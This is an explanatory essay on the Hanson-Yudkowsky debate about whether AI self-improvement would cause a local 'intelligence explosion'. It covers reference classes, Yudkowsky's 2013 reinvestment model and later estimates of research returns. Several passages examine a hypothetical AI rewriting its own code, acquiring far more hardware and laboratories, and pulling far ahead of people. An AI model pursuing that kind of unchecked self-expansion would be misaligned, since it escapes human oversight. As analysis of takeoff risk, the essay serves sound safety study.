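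Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to stop the discussion, and had written far more about the subject than one projection from past growth. He saw inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, and thought the useful question was how well grounded each side's concepts were. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to close off debate. But in June 2008 Hanson had told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next jump as an exception, and calling them excuses discourages people from looking at the reasons.

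### The curve that shifted

Yudkowsky's second idea was the *Lucas critique*, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that inflation tended to be high when unemployment was low, and vice versa, a relation called the Phillips curve. This suggested that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the data came from years when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped doing so to push unemployment lower still, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation and planned for it. The curve shifted, and the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together.

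In 1976 Lucas drew the general lesson that a pattern observed under one policy may not survive a change of policy, so forecasters should model the underlying factors that stay the same, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Economists call these factors microfoundations. Yudkowsky thought growth curves since the arrival of humans had the same weakness as the Phillips curve, because a self-improving AI would change the kind of mind that had produced them.

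The example was well chosen because it was a historical case in which extrapolating a trend had clashed with reasoning about its causes, which Yudkowsky had tried and failed to think of in 2008. It also came from economics, the field where Hanson wanted people to look for their concepts. But the critique shows only that a curve may break when its causes change. No one can use it to predict which way the curve will go, let alone whether one project will end up far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky needed a causal model of his own to predict that.

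### Kurzweil's chart and the faster engineers

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a 2001 conversation with Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a chart on which a $1,000 computer first matched a human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on the same steady Moore's Law trend. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the trend past the point where machines with a billion times a person's computing power could work on chips. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because it treated the trend as fixed and assumed the superintelligence would do whatever was needed to preserve it. He added that it would be unfair to hold Kurzweil to an answer given on the spot, or to treat him as a stand-in for Hanson, though he felt a similar tension in both men's arguments.

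In Yudkowsky's account, chips improve because engineers solve problems of some underlying difficulty. Each doubling takes about eighteen months at the speed engineers think now, and should take less time if they thought faster. Taken literally, this means that engineers who ran on their own chips would need eighteen months for one doubling, nine for the next and four and a half for the one after, and would reach infinite speed within three years. Yudkowsky did not believe these figures, but he did believe that faster thinking would shorten the doubling time. He imagined a sceptic asking who had ever measured this "difficulty", when anyone can count transistors. He replied by asking whether minds a million times faster than ours would still take a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips.

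It is hard to say yes to that, at least for the part of the work that consists of thinking. Yudkowsky acknowledged that experiments and factories would still take time, but he argued that no smooth rise in difficulty could cancel the benefit. A smooth rise that steep would already have slowed human engineers to less than exponential progress, which had not happened. To cancel the benefit, the problems would have to become much harder just as AIs began to work on them.

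This second step is weaker because, by Yudkowsky's own account, Intel had put exponentially more money and researcher-hours into each generation of chips, so the engineers' effort had grown even if their brains had not changed. He also suggested in a footnote that Intel might have adjusted its spending to keep to the expected schedule, in which case progress could have looked regular even if the difficulty of improving chips had varied irregularly. He did not see how to check this from available data.

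### What Hanson's model left out

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's formal model of an economy with machine workers had the same fault. In the model, owners of computers can turn them into labour by copying ems, and growth accelerates as ems become cheaper. Yudkowsky objected that the model included only the number of minds. Owners could also use the same computing power for faster, larger or better-designed minds. He expected all of these to bring higher returns, and leaving them out seemed to imply that they were worth little.

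Commenting on a draft of the paper, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model did not mean he thought it "so small as to be negligible", and that models usually have to leave out important factors. Yudkowsky printed the comment in a footnote and called it "surely true", but argued that the omissions in this case produced "a predictable directional bias", because faster, larger and better minds would all increase growth.

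The two had discussed the same model in December 2008. Hanson explained that it treated labour as a single quantity covering the number of workers and their hours, training and speed. Yudkowsky answered that a firm with chips a hundred times as fast could run the same researchers a hundred times faster or run a hundred times as many, and would choose whichever worked better, so the gain must be at least as large as the gain from speed alone. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently from their number. Given that concession, it is fair to call his estimate low in this respect. To show that it was low overall, Yudkowsky would also have had to consider omissions that made the estimate too high, such as obstacles that get worse as growth accelerates.

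Even if Yudkowsky was right about the bias, it concerned speed, and the two men did not disagree so much about speed. Hanson already expected an economy that doubled in weeks or months. If every firm had faster researchers, the whole economy would grow faster still, and nothing in the chip example implies that only one firm would have them.

### Different classes and exact answers

Yudkowsky had two further objections to the outside view. The first was that everyone who used it seemed to choose a different reference class and get a different answer. Besides Kurzweil's and Hanson's classes, he cited a LessWrong user who grouped the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. In the 2010 post, Yudkowsky offered his own class, great changes in how optimisation works, whose two members were the origin of life and the appearance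 of human design. He then raised the second objection, that any outcome would fit one of these classes afterwards. If a foom came, people could say that it had resembled the origin of life; if the whole economy accelerated, that it had resembled farming; and if nothing happened, that it was a failed prophecy.

Yudkowsky admitted that people who reason from causes also disagree. But he thought they could check each proposed cause against evidence, whereas he did not know what to do when two people simply chose different reference classes. Hanson, however, had given reasons for his choice. He had argued that a foom would be a jump in broad capacity and that economists study the growth of broad capacity. Those reasons can be criticized in the same way as a causal claim. Choosing a class well also takes some causal reasoning, as Yudkowsky had told Hanson in 2008.

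Yudkowsky also objected that the answers were too exact. He did not think anyone could know that the economy's next doubling time would be between a month and a year, the range he took from Hanson's work. He recognised that this was close to arguing "I don't know, so you can't know either", and that such arguments deserve suspicion. A better reason to agree with him is that the ranges attributed to Hanson vary widely. Hanson's 2008 post gave a week to a month, and Yudkowsky's 2010 post credited Hanson with one to two weeks. Together the three ranges run from one week to a year, a factor of about fifty.

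### What would count against a reference class

One can test a class by asking whether someone could have predicted its later members from its early ones. The doubling times below are Hanson's, as Yudkowsky reported them in 2010, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

| Growth period | Doubling time | Speedup over the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size) | 34 million years | none |
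| Human hunters (population) | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farmers | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industrial economy, recent rate | 15 years | about 57 times |

Someone who knew only the first speedup would have expected farmers to double about every 1,550 years, but they doubled every 860. Someone who knew the first two would have expected industry to double every three to six years, but it took fifteen. These errors are small for a series in which the doubling time fell more than two-million-fold. The same method predicts a doubling time of three weeks to three months for the next period. But there are only two tests, and Hanson compiled the figures knowing how history had turned out. The series also switches from brain size to population to economic output, which makes it less clear that the speedups are the same kind of event.

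When Yudkowsky asked in 2008 how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, so a break in the series would be only weak evidence against him. A better test of his position is how widely the gains from the next jump are shared. If one group ended up with a much larger share than the first industrial nations got, that would count against both the trend he relied on and his explanation of it.

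Hanson's preference for tested concepts also has a limit, because a successful test supports only the parts of a theory that its tested predictions depend on. In 2008 Yudkowsky looked at a well-known growth model in which new ideas come from combining old ones. The model's conclusions depended only on the assumption that there are more ideas than people to explore them, so its fit to the data was no evidence that ideas really arise by combination. Yudkowsky also asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson replied that observers at that time might well have had too little evidence to do a decent job. His rule can therefore fail in the situation Yudkowsky worried about, though untested concepts would not necessarily have done better.

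### What would count against a causal model

In 2008, Yudkowsky used the death of Socrates to defend causal reasoning. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it killed other people, or from what its poison does to the connection between nerves and muscles. The second method works even for a poison nobody has yet taken, if one knows how similar molecules behave. That condition is a serious difficulty for his argument about AI, because he admitted in the 2013 paper that nobody had a strong grasp of the possible algorithms for thinking, or of how hard it is to improve them.

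He did say in advance what his view ruled out, which is more than many forecasters do. In December 2008 he listed outcomes that should not happen:

- A crude self-modifying AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very clever person and then stops.
- Programmers push an AI that hardly modifies itself up to human level and somewhat beyond, and it goes on improving smoothly without ever gaining insight into its own workings.
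- Many specialised AIs, each at human level or better only in its own field, trade knowledge and skills and accelerate together.

The second and third are more useful tests because people could observe either without first seeing a runaway AI. He weakened the second a little by allowing that programmers might get such a system smoothly as far as average human ability. He thought this was unlikely and said it would count against him "to some degree".

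Hanson's rule was to test new concepts "near", where evidence is plentiful, before applying them "far". In 2013 Yudkowsky partly met this demand by proposing to express each side's view as explicit curves relating investment in thinking to the results. Each side would state which curves it thought history had ruled out, and researchers would then compare the remaining curves in a common model. He preferred this to choosing one historical curve as the pattern for AI, because the record contains very different curves that a good model would have to fit. For example, exponentially more computing power had brought chess programs only steady gains in rating, while the number of books written in Europe rose sharply after the invention of printing.

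The plan would expose hidden assumptions, but Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave much room for error. He expected at best a few yes-or-no answers, including, he thought, that AI does go foom. If a trustworthy-looking model implied the opposite, he would try to be curious and judge it fairly, but he admitted that he probably could not help expecting to find a mistake in it.

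## Yudkowsky's 2013 model of reinvested intelligence

The curves that Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down describe *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, or how much extra thinking ability results when an AI, or a whole economy, uses thinking ability to produce more of it. The question goes back to 1965, when I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky thought the size of the returns was an open problem. In *New report*, the LessWrong post announcing his paper, he put the question as "does this process die out or blow up?"

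Good's argument needs an assumption that the philosopher David Chalmers had already named the "proportionality thesis". It holds that, among systems of a certain kind, a given increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky asked what happens if the second increase is smaller or larger than the first, and how long each step takes.

### The pile in Chicago

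To separate those two things, Yudkowsky returned to the reactor from which he had taken the number *k* in 2008. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi and his team were testing a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled, because *k* was still below one. At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted that the level would now keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, before the team shut the pile down.

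Anyone who knew only the earlier readings would have expected the level to settle again, but Fermi could predict the change because he understood how the atoms behaved.

The pile's k was 1.0006, so the neutron level took about 1,150 rounds of fission to double. The rounds were slow on average because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, as the fission fragments decay. Without these late neutrons, k would have been only 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. With the same return per round, reinvesting it sooner would have made the growth 1,200 times as fast.

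It is easy to confuse k with the speed of growth, which also depends on how long each round takes. A reader of the announcement wondered why money in the bank, with a k of perhaps 1.02, was not more explosive than the pile, which had a lower k. Each round of bank interest takes a year, whereas each round in the pile took about a tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky thought an AI would prefer a gain of 0.1% an hour to a 100-fold gain after a year, because the hourly gain compounds to about 6,300-fold over a year. He therefore expected it to rewrite its own code or rent computers before building a chip factory. But the AI would need to find 8,760 such improvements in a row to get that yearly gain, and he accepted that changes to its code would eventually reach a limit.

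### Three values of k

Suppose each round of improvement leads to another round k times as large. The table gives the size of the fiftieth round after a starting round of one unit.

| k | Size of the fiftieth round |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 |
| 1.0006 (the Chicago pile) | 1.03 |
| 1.1 | 117 |
| 2.3 (roughly, a nuclear explosion) | about 10^18 |

If k is 0.9, each round is smaller than the last, and the total never exceeds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units.

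Yudkowsky described three possible futures for different values of k. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. The argument for it is that most interesting computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal improvement in results, so returns grow only as the logarithm of the work. Using logarithms to base ten, 1,000 units of work return 3. Adding those 3 units to the AI's work raises the return only to log 1,003, or about 3.0013, and further rounds barely change it. In this future, engineers might build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann and find it not worth the cost, because the easy discoveries have already been made and a million copies achieve only slightly more than one.

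Readers pointed out that the formula in the paper's first version soon required the logarithm of a negative number. Yudkowsky corrected it and told them that his meaning would be better captured if the rate of progress depended on the logarithm of everything accumulated so far. In that version the AI does not stall. If it starts with 1,000 units and initially adds 3 per round, it adds about 3.6 per round a thousand rounds later. Such strongly diminishing returns rule out an explosion but allow slow progress to continue indefinitely.

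In "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one. World output has grown roughly exponentially for decades without collapsing or exploding, and on this view machine researchers would not change the pattern. AIs would do a small part of the economy's thinking at first and more as they became cheaper, until the economy's doubling time fell to between a month and a year. No single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of the progress. In a footnote, Yudkowsky attributed this rough view to Hanson, "although he hasn't confirmed that this is a fair representation".

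The "intelligence explosion" requires a k well above one and a short wait between rounds of improvement. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI rewrites its software or obtains far more hardware, then uses the gain to find the next improvement. It continues until it can solve problems such as predicting how proteins fold, which nobody had solved in 2013. It then uses the protein laboratories he had mentioned at Jane Street to develop molecular machinery and faster processors.

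Yudkowsky warned that these cases were points on a spectrum that combines several separate questions into one. This matters most for the case he attributed to Hanson, because Hanson already expected very fast growth for the world as a whole and doubted only that a single project could have a large k of its own.

The examples also keep k fixed. Fermi could do this by leaving the rod where it was, but nothing keeps k fixed for an AI. If k started at 1.5 and fell by 5% each round, each of the next eight rounds would be larger than the last, reaching about six times the starting size, and later rounds would shrink. A foom therefore requires k to stay above one until the AI is far ahead of people, and most of the paper's evidence is about whether it would.

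### Engineers who run on their own chips

In the paper, Yudkowsky derives a runaway process from equations only once, in the speed-up example that grew out of his conversation with Kurzweil. Each doubling of chip speed takes half as long as the one before (18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on) because the engineers run on the chips and speed up with them. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 18 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 18 × 2 = 36 months.

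The same idea works without separate steps. Let y be the amount of thinking time the engineers have had so far. Computer speed grows exponentially with it, so in suitable units the speed is e^y. Engineers who run on the computers accumulate thinking time at that speed, which gives

dy/dt = e^y.

Dividing by e^y and integrating gives e^(−y) = c − t, or y = −ln(c − t), where c depends on the starting point. As t approaches c, y goes to infinity. With an 18-month doubling time, this happens after about 26 months rather than 36, because the engineers benefit from each small gain immediately instead of waiting for a complete doubling.

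Yudkowsky did not take this example literally. He thought physical limits would stop the curve, and he no longer expected chip speed to matter much. At seventeen, he had gone around asking what would happen once computers did the research on computers. By 2013 he thought an AI would gain far more from better algorithms, and he remarked that the planet's dominant species is not the one with the fastest neurons. He kept the example because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones.

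A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the equations leave out the time chip-makers need to build factories. If 3 of the 18 months in each doubling go on construction that faster thinking cannot shorten, the doubling time falls towards 3 months but no further. Growth ends up six times as fast as before but remains exponential, so it no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. The construction time slows growth as the delayed neutrons did in the Chicago reactor. The result is the ordinary exponential growth that Hanson had predicted in 2008 for feedback loops.

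The blog post *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) disputed the assumption that the human engineers had stayed constant. Their DNA had barely changed, but their education, software and machines had improved throughout. If so, the 18-month figure already includes some reinvestment, and the equations count part of the gain twice. Yudkowsky could answer that nobody had yet been able to use such gains to speed up the brain itself. He could then still predict faster progress, but not how much faster.

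### Five million years of evolution

Yudkowsky still based his view that k would stay high mainly on his 2008 argument from the evolution of the human brain. By his figures, 3.2 million years separate the small-brained *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each step in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

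Yudkowsky knew that the named fossils are arbitrary markers, and he thought it very likely that selection had come to favour brains more strongly as hominids did more with them. If so, the later steps took more selection pressure than the dates suggest. His answer used standard population genetics. A mutation that raises its carriers' expected number of offspring by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. In a population of N, the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. For an advantage of 3% among 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06% and the time about 87,500 generations, which is more than two million years at 25 years each. The benefits of new brain mutations therefore cannot have shrunk very far, or evolution would almost have stopped.

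This is the most rigorous step in his argument from evolution, but it sets a minimum for gains in offspring, not in intelligence. Yudkowsky himself noted that the two could differ if people compete for the cleverest mates, because someone only slightly cleverer than the rest may then have many more children. An AI working on protein folding gets no such advantage from being slightly better.

Yudkowsky also drew an inference from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking added little to fitness, natural selection would favor a smaller brain that used less energy. Instead, hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concluded that better brain designs had made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on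 lighting. He did not use the fourfold increase to measure the benefit of a larger brain, because he thought most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees came from brain design.

He also thought that brains had not been under strong pressure to grow further in recent times, since people with large heads are born without killing their mothers. A reader objected that childbirth killed a fair number of women before modern medicine, as one would expect in a species close to the limit on head size at birth. If the reader is right, the objection helps Yudkowsky's argument, because larger brains may still have been well worth having when brains stopped growing.

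A more serious difficulty is that human intelligence evolved through natural selection, an outside process. *Homo erectus* did not design *Homo sapiens*. To extend the argument to self-improvement, Yudkowsky "fold[ed] in" the curve by imagining a mind that uses its own ability to improve itself. Such a mind should either be too weak to make progress or break through and accelerate, with only a narrow range between, if the difficulty keeps rising as gently above the human level as it did below it. He had no observations from above that level, and argued only that nobody had a reason to expect the difficulty to start rising sharply there.

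### Culture as the rival explanation

Hanson could accept the fossil record and still deny that it shows large returns on brain design. He had argued at Jane Street that humans won by accumulating culture, and he made the point more fully in his book *The Age of Em*. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes the passage, which gives fifteen reasons to doubt a local explosion. Two of them bear on evolution. Hanson argued that the difference between humans and other primates at first made innovation faster without directly improving performance, and that sharing culture probably has a threshold, which a small difference in brains could be enough to cross. The list is brief, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the works it cites support it less strongly than the wording suggests.

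This explanation weakens the fossil argument because Yudkowsky judged hominid progress partly by tools and campfires, which culture produces. Brains could have improved by ever smaller amounts while culture accumulated ever faster, and the remains might still show steady progress. He also argued that if returns had been diminishing, another species should nearly have caught up with humans, the way many species are about equally poisonous, but a threshold for culture would also leave one species far ahead.

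Yudkowsky discussed at length the objection to his own view that speech and writing were a gain a species can make only once, so an AI should not expect to repeat it. He replied that people may have barely crossed the threshold, since they cannot copy a skill from one head to another as AIs could. He also doubted that such a young species could already be almost all the way across. He then raised a counterargument that going from no sharing of knowledge to a little might bring most of the benefit, and that a thousand perfect sharers might still lose to a hundred million poor ones. He responded that the printing press came long after writing and still seemed to bring greater returns than either speech or writing.

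The printing press is good evidence that people could still gain from sharing more knowledge. Because it left readers' brains unchanged, it is poor evidence for returns on better brains. It worked by connecting many people, so it fits Hanson's view at least as well as Yudkowsky's.

### Engineers compared with evolution

Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that engineers would find hard what evolution had found easy, because evolution cannot plan ahead. It has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because a half-finished one is useless, but an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building it. He expected every stage in developing intelligence to be easier for engineers than for natural selection, although evolution had a long head start.

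This alone does not rule out a slow approach to human level. Engineers might take eighty years to match *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match modern humans, and still be faster than evolution at both steps. Yudkowsky said he would be "astonished" by that, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, so anyone who could build a chimpanzee-level mind should have little left to do to build a human-level one.

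Yudkowsky noted in a footnote that his argument from shared brain structure has an exception. Engineers might match the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain, as they had built chess programs that beat people by methods useless for anything else. He said he would fall back on this explanation if the slow approach turned out to be true, but he gave no strong reason to think it improbable beforehand.

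### Faster minds and more minds

Yudkowsky ranked the ways to use computing power on minds as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". He put speed above quantity because some steps must follow others. Nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and nobody could invent the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Neurons are so slow that a mental act lasting a second has at most about a hundred successive steps. A conversation that ran without a pause for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would be about 10^12 remarks long, while an ordinary processor of 2013 performed about 10^14 successive operations in a day.

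Yudkowsky accepted that physicists who thought twice as fast would not get their particle accelerators any sooner. But he argued that researchers' thinking limits most laboratories more than their instruments do, since most laboratories close at night. Several researchers replied under Yudkowsky's announcement that their laboratories ran experiments or programs around the clock. One estimated that he spent about a week of every month waiting for code, though he agreed that people caused most of the delay. By his estimate, infinitely fast researchers would finish the work only four times as fast unless the code also ran faster.

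Yudkowsky used a 1999 chess game to show how poorly people combine their abilities. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played on the internet against a team of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. By Yudkowsky's count, one brain with 10^14 connections had beaten a team whose brains had about 10^18 in total. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussion, and added a note that this weakened the evidence "substantially". A majority vote of mostly weaker players is also a bad model of a research group. Yudkowsky told a reader that teams of up to five people gain ability almost in proportion to their size.

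His other example, which he had also used at Jane Street, was science. The number of published papers was doubling about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970. He considered several explanations, including that problems might get harder as fast as new scientists arrive, or that discoveries might have to come one after another. He admitted that in either case AIs that expanded onto more hardware would do little better than people. He preferred to blame human institutions, for instance a habit of leaving room for only a few "heroes" in any field, which would not hold back a single AI. But he also wrote that the sociology of science was not really his field, and he gave no evidence favoring his explanation over the others.

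This choice affects his estimate of what an AI has to beat. Multiplying seven billion people by the activity of their neurons gives about 10^26 operations per second. Yudkowsky argued that this figure should be reduced because most people are not scientists, scientists spend years at school and hours asleep, and they repeat one another's work, but he did not combine these reductions into a new figure. He suspected that the computation that actually goes into a scientific problem might be no more than a moderately well-funded project could buy.

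Yudkowsky anticipated that Hanson would ask why AIs would not also have to spend most of their effort earning a living. He answered that an AI far ahead of its rivals could earn money with little effort and spend the rest of its time on research. But this answer assumes the lead that the argument was supposed to explain. Yudkowsky acknowledged the disagreement and said he expected such a lead.

### What chess programs show

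Yudkowsky's clearest numbers for quality came from chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, ran at 11.8 billion operations per second and had a rating of about 2,700. The later program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 at 2.4 billion operations per second, about a fifth of the computing power. A player with a 500-point rating lead should score about 95% in a match. Yudkowsky inferred that better algorithms usually improve performance more than better hardware does.

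In *The Age of Em*, Hanson cited a 2013 survey by the researcher Katja Grace for the view that progress in algorithms seems to depend on progress in hardware. Programmers with cheap machines can try more ideas. The chess record can't show whether algorithms improve independently of hardware, because both improved over the same years. Human programmers made the improvements, and a chess program does not write a better one however well it plays, so the record measures returns on investment in chess but provides little evidence about reinvestment.

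Chess also illustrates the difficulty of measuring intelligence. One reader of the paper did not see what a "linear" or "exponential" increase in intelligence would mean without a numerical scale. Each doubling of a chess program's computing power adds a roughly equal number of rating points, which looks like a diminishing return. But every 400 points multiplies the expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Yudkowsky left intelligence undefined, describing it as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains", to avoid building his own theory into the question. That is reasonable for posing the problem, but nobody can say whether k is above one without first choosing how to measure intelligence.

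### How capable the first system must be

Good had imagined the process beginning with a machine that surpasses people at everything. Yudkowsky thought this far more than necessary, since natural selection produced humans without thinking, over the course of perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. His upper limit on the ability needed was an AI like von Neumann, but faster and able to work on many things in parallel. He argued that if such an AI could not improve itself, people could not improve it either. His lower limit was the programs of his day, including optimising compilers and programs that imitate evolution, none of which had taken off. He guessed that the threshold lay somewhere between the two, because an AI might be a worse computer scientist than a person, yet make many more improvements and use each of them in its next search.

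He also described how this guess could fail. Mice would do no better than chance at redesigning mice, and perhaps no affordable AI can likewise advance its own development until it is good enough to do real computer science. Human researchers would have to do all the work until then. This is close to what Hanson expected of a new technology, at least in the early stages.

Yudkowsky turned his ignorance into a probability with Laplace's rule of succession, which can estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. He imagined a frontier that AI crosses whenever no earlier program has matched a new one in both the number of designs it searches and how cleverly it searches them. Suppose there have been a hundred crossings without a foom. The rule gives a chance of about 1% that the next crossing will start one, and almost 50% that at least one of the next hundred will. Yudkowsky did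 not give these figures, but they follow from the rule and fit his conclusion that the next crossing is probably safe while the risk over decades is much higher. However, the rule would give the same figures for any event that had not happened in a hundred trials, even an impossible one, so it adds no evidence about whether a foom will happen.

### From arguments to growth curves

Very little of the paper is proof. The speed-up equations are valid, but they describe engineers who need only time to think. The genetic formulas are standard results about a process whose product does not improve its designer. The rest is informal argument. Yudkowsky answers Hanson most directly in the passages on culture and on adding more minds, and gives much less space to Hanson's question of whether one project could keep its gains.

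Yudkowsky's plan to replace the informal parts with explicit growth curves had three steps. Researchers would begin by writing each person's position, one at a time, as formulas that relate investment to results. Hanson's might include a curve for how research output changes as the number of minds grows, and Yudkowsky's might include one for the gain from redesigning a single mind. Researchers would also have to list the past events that support each position. This would not yet show who was right.

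They would then put all the positions into a common format and draw up a large table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which historical facts are hard to reconcile with them. Readers could see, for example, whether only one side has to assume a sudden bend in a curve.

The last step was to build a single model with a wide enough range of curves to include one close to the truth. Researchers would give simpler curves more weight, adjust the weights to fit history, and use the reweighted curves to make a forecast. They would also change or remove parts of the model to see how much the forecast depended on them. Yudkowsky thought the project might take a doctoral thesis or several paid researchers, and that even then people might not trust the result.

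Yudkowsky said that MIRI would fund such work only if the researcher had no strong bias towards any answer, including a neutral or an uncertain one. That standard would have ruled him out, because he already believed that history excludes most regular curves that do not lead to a foom, although nobody had yet written the curves down. A model that predicted a foom would not change his plans, but one that predicted no foom would change them drastically. He expected to find a mistake in any such model, so he counted on colleagues and outsiders with weaker opinions to judge it more fairly.

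## Attempts to measure the returns since 2013

MIRI began collecting data for Yudkowsky's research plan the same year he published it. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace (2013) studied how fast programs had improved at six kinds of problem and tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster hardware. According to MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, the study was meant to shed light on "intelligence explosion microeconomics", and Hanson had already discussed one of its findings.

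Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and Go programs about one stone (a step in the game's handicap system) a year for three. Hardware seemed to account for roughly half of the progress in both games, though the chess estimates were noisy. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold. In contests for programs that solve logic problems, performance rose by 5–15% a year. Some optimisation programs doubled in speed every year on the same hardware, but Grace had heard of them partly because they had improved so fast. In machine learning, gains in accuracy were shrinking, except on some vision tasks. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later warned that these figures stop in 2013 and that machine learning had since sped up.

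Overall, Grace estimated that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, mostly in small steps, so progress was fairly smooth from year to year. This smoothness supports Hanson's view, since a small team is less likely to leap ahead if no single idea helps very much. Yudkowsky's view gets partial support from the size of the gains, because algorithms can improve without new factories. But he had inferred from a few chess programs that algorithms usually matter more than hardware, while Grace's longer record showed the two contributing about equally.

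Grace had hardly any data on how much effort programmers put in, so she could not work out what return they got for it. Even when a chess program has a single author, outsiders don't know how many hours the author worked or how many of the ideas came from other people. For the same reason, she could not test whether larger teams made faster progress.

The same progress in chess can look steady or exponential depending on the scale used to measure it. She suggested that to predict whether self-improvement would accelerate, researchers should probably measure the output in the same units as the input. If the input is research, they should measure how much research the improved AI can do.

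### The number r

Most later work measures the returns by estimating *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much useful work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the total research ever done on the software makes it 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as efficient.

Doubling the efficiency therefore requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Once the software is twice as efficient, the same computers do research twice as fast. The next doubling then takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

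| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of the eleventh doubling, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 1.9 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

An r above one is a stricter condition than Yudkowsky's k above one, because a reactor with a fixed k just above one only grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Software does the same when r is exactly one, and its doublings get progressively shorter only if r is higher. If r is below one, progress slows but does not stop. With r at 0.8, for example, efficiency eventually rises as the fourth power of time.

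Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the same condition from an equation that economists often use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

A is software quality and E is the research effort at that moment. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures the gain from having more researchers work at once. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above one. The simpler derivation above assumes λ = 1.

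Researchers have studied Yudkowsky's question using the economics of growth, as Hanson recommended in 2013. Tom Davidson did so in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe Davidson's report as an early formal model of AI takeoff. They also point out that I. J. Good overstated his case when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Even machines that can do all AI research might not cause one, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines improve.

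### Estimates on both sides of one

If software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort, but both rates are hard to measure. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated r for several branches of AI, measuring effort by the number of people publishing papers in each. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden of the research group Forethought used data on computer vision. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli looked mainly at how fast the cost of running a model falls, and compared the results with a 2024 estimate for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues.

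| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
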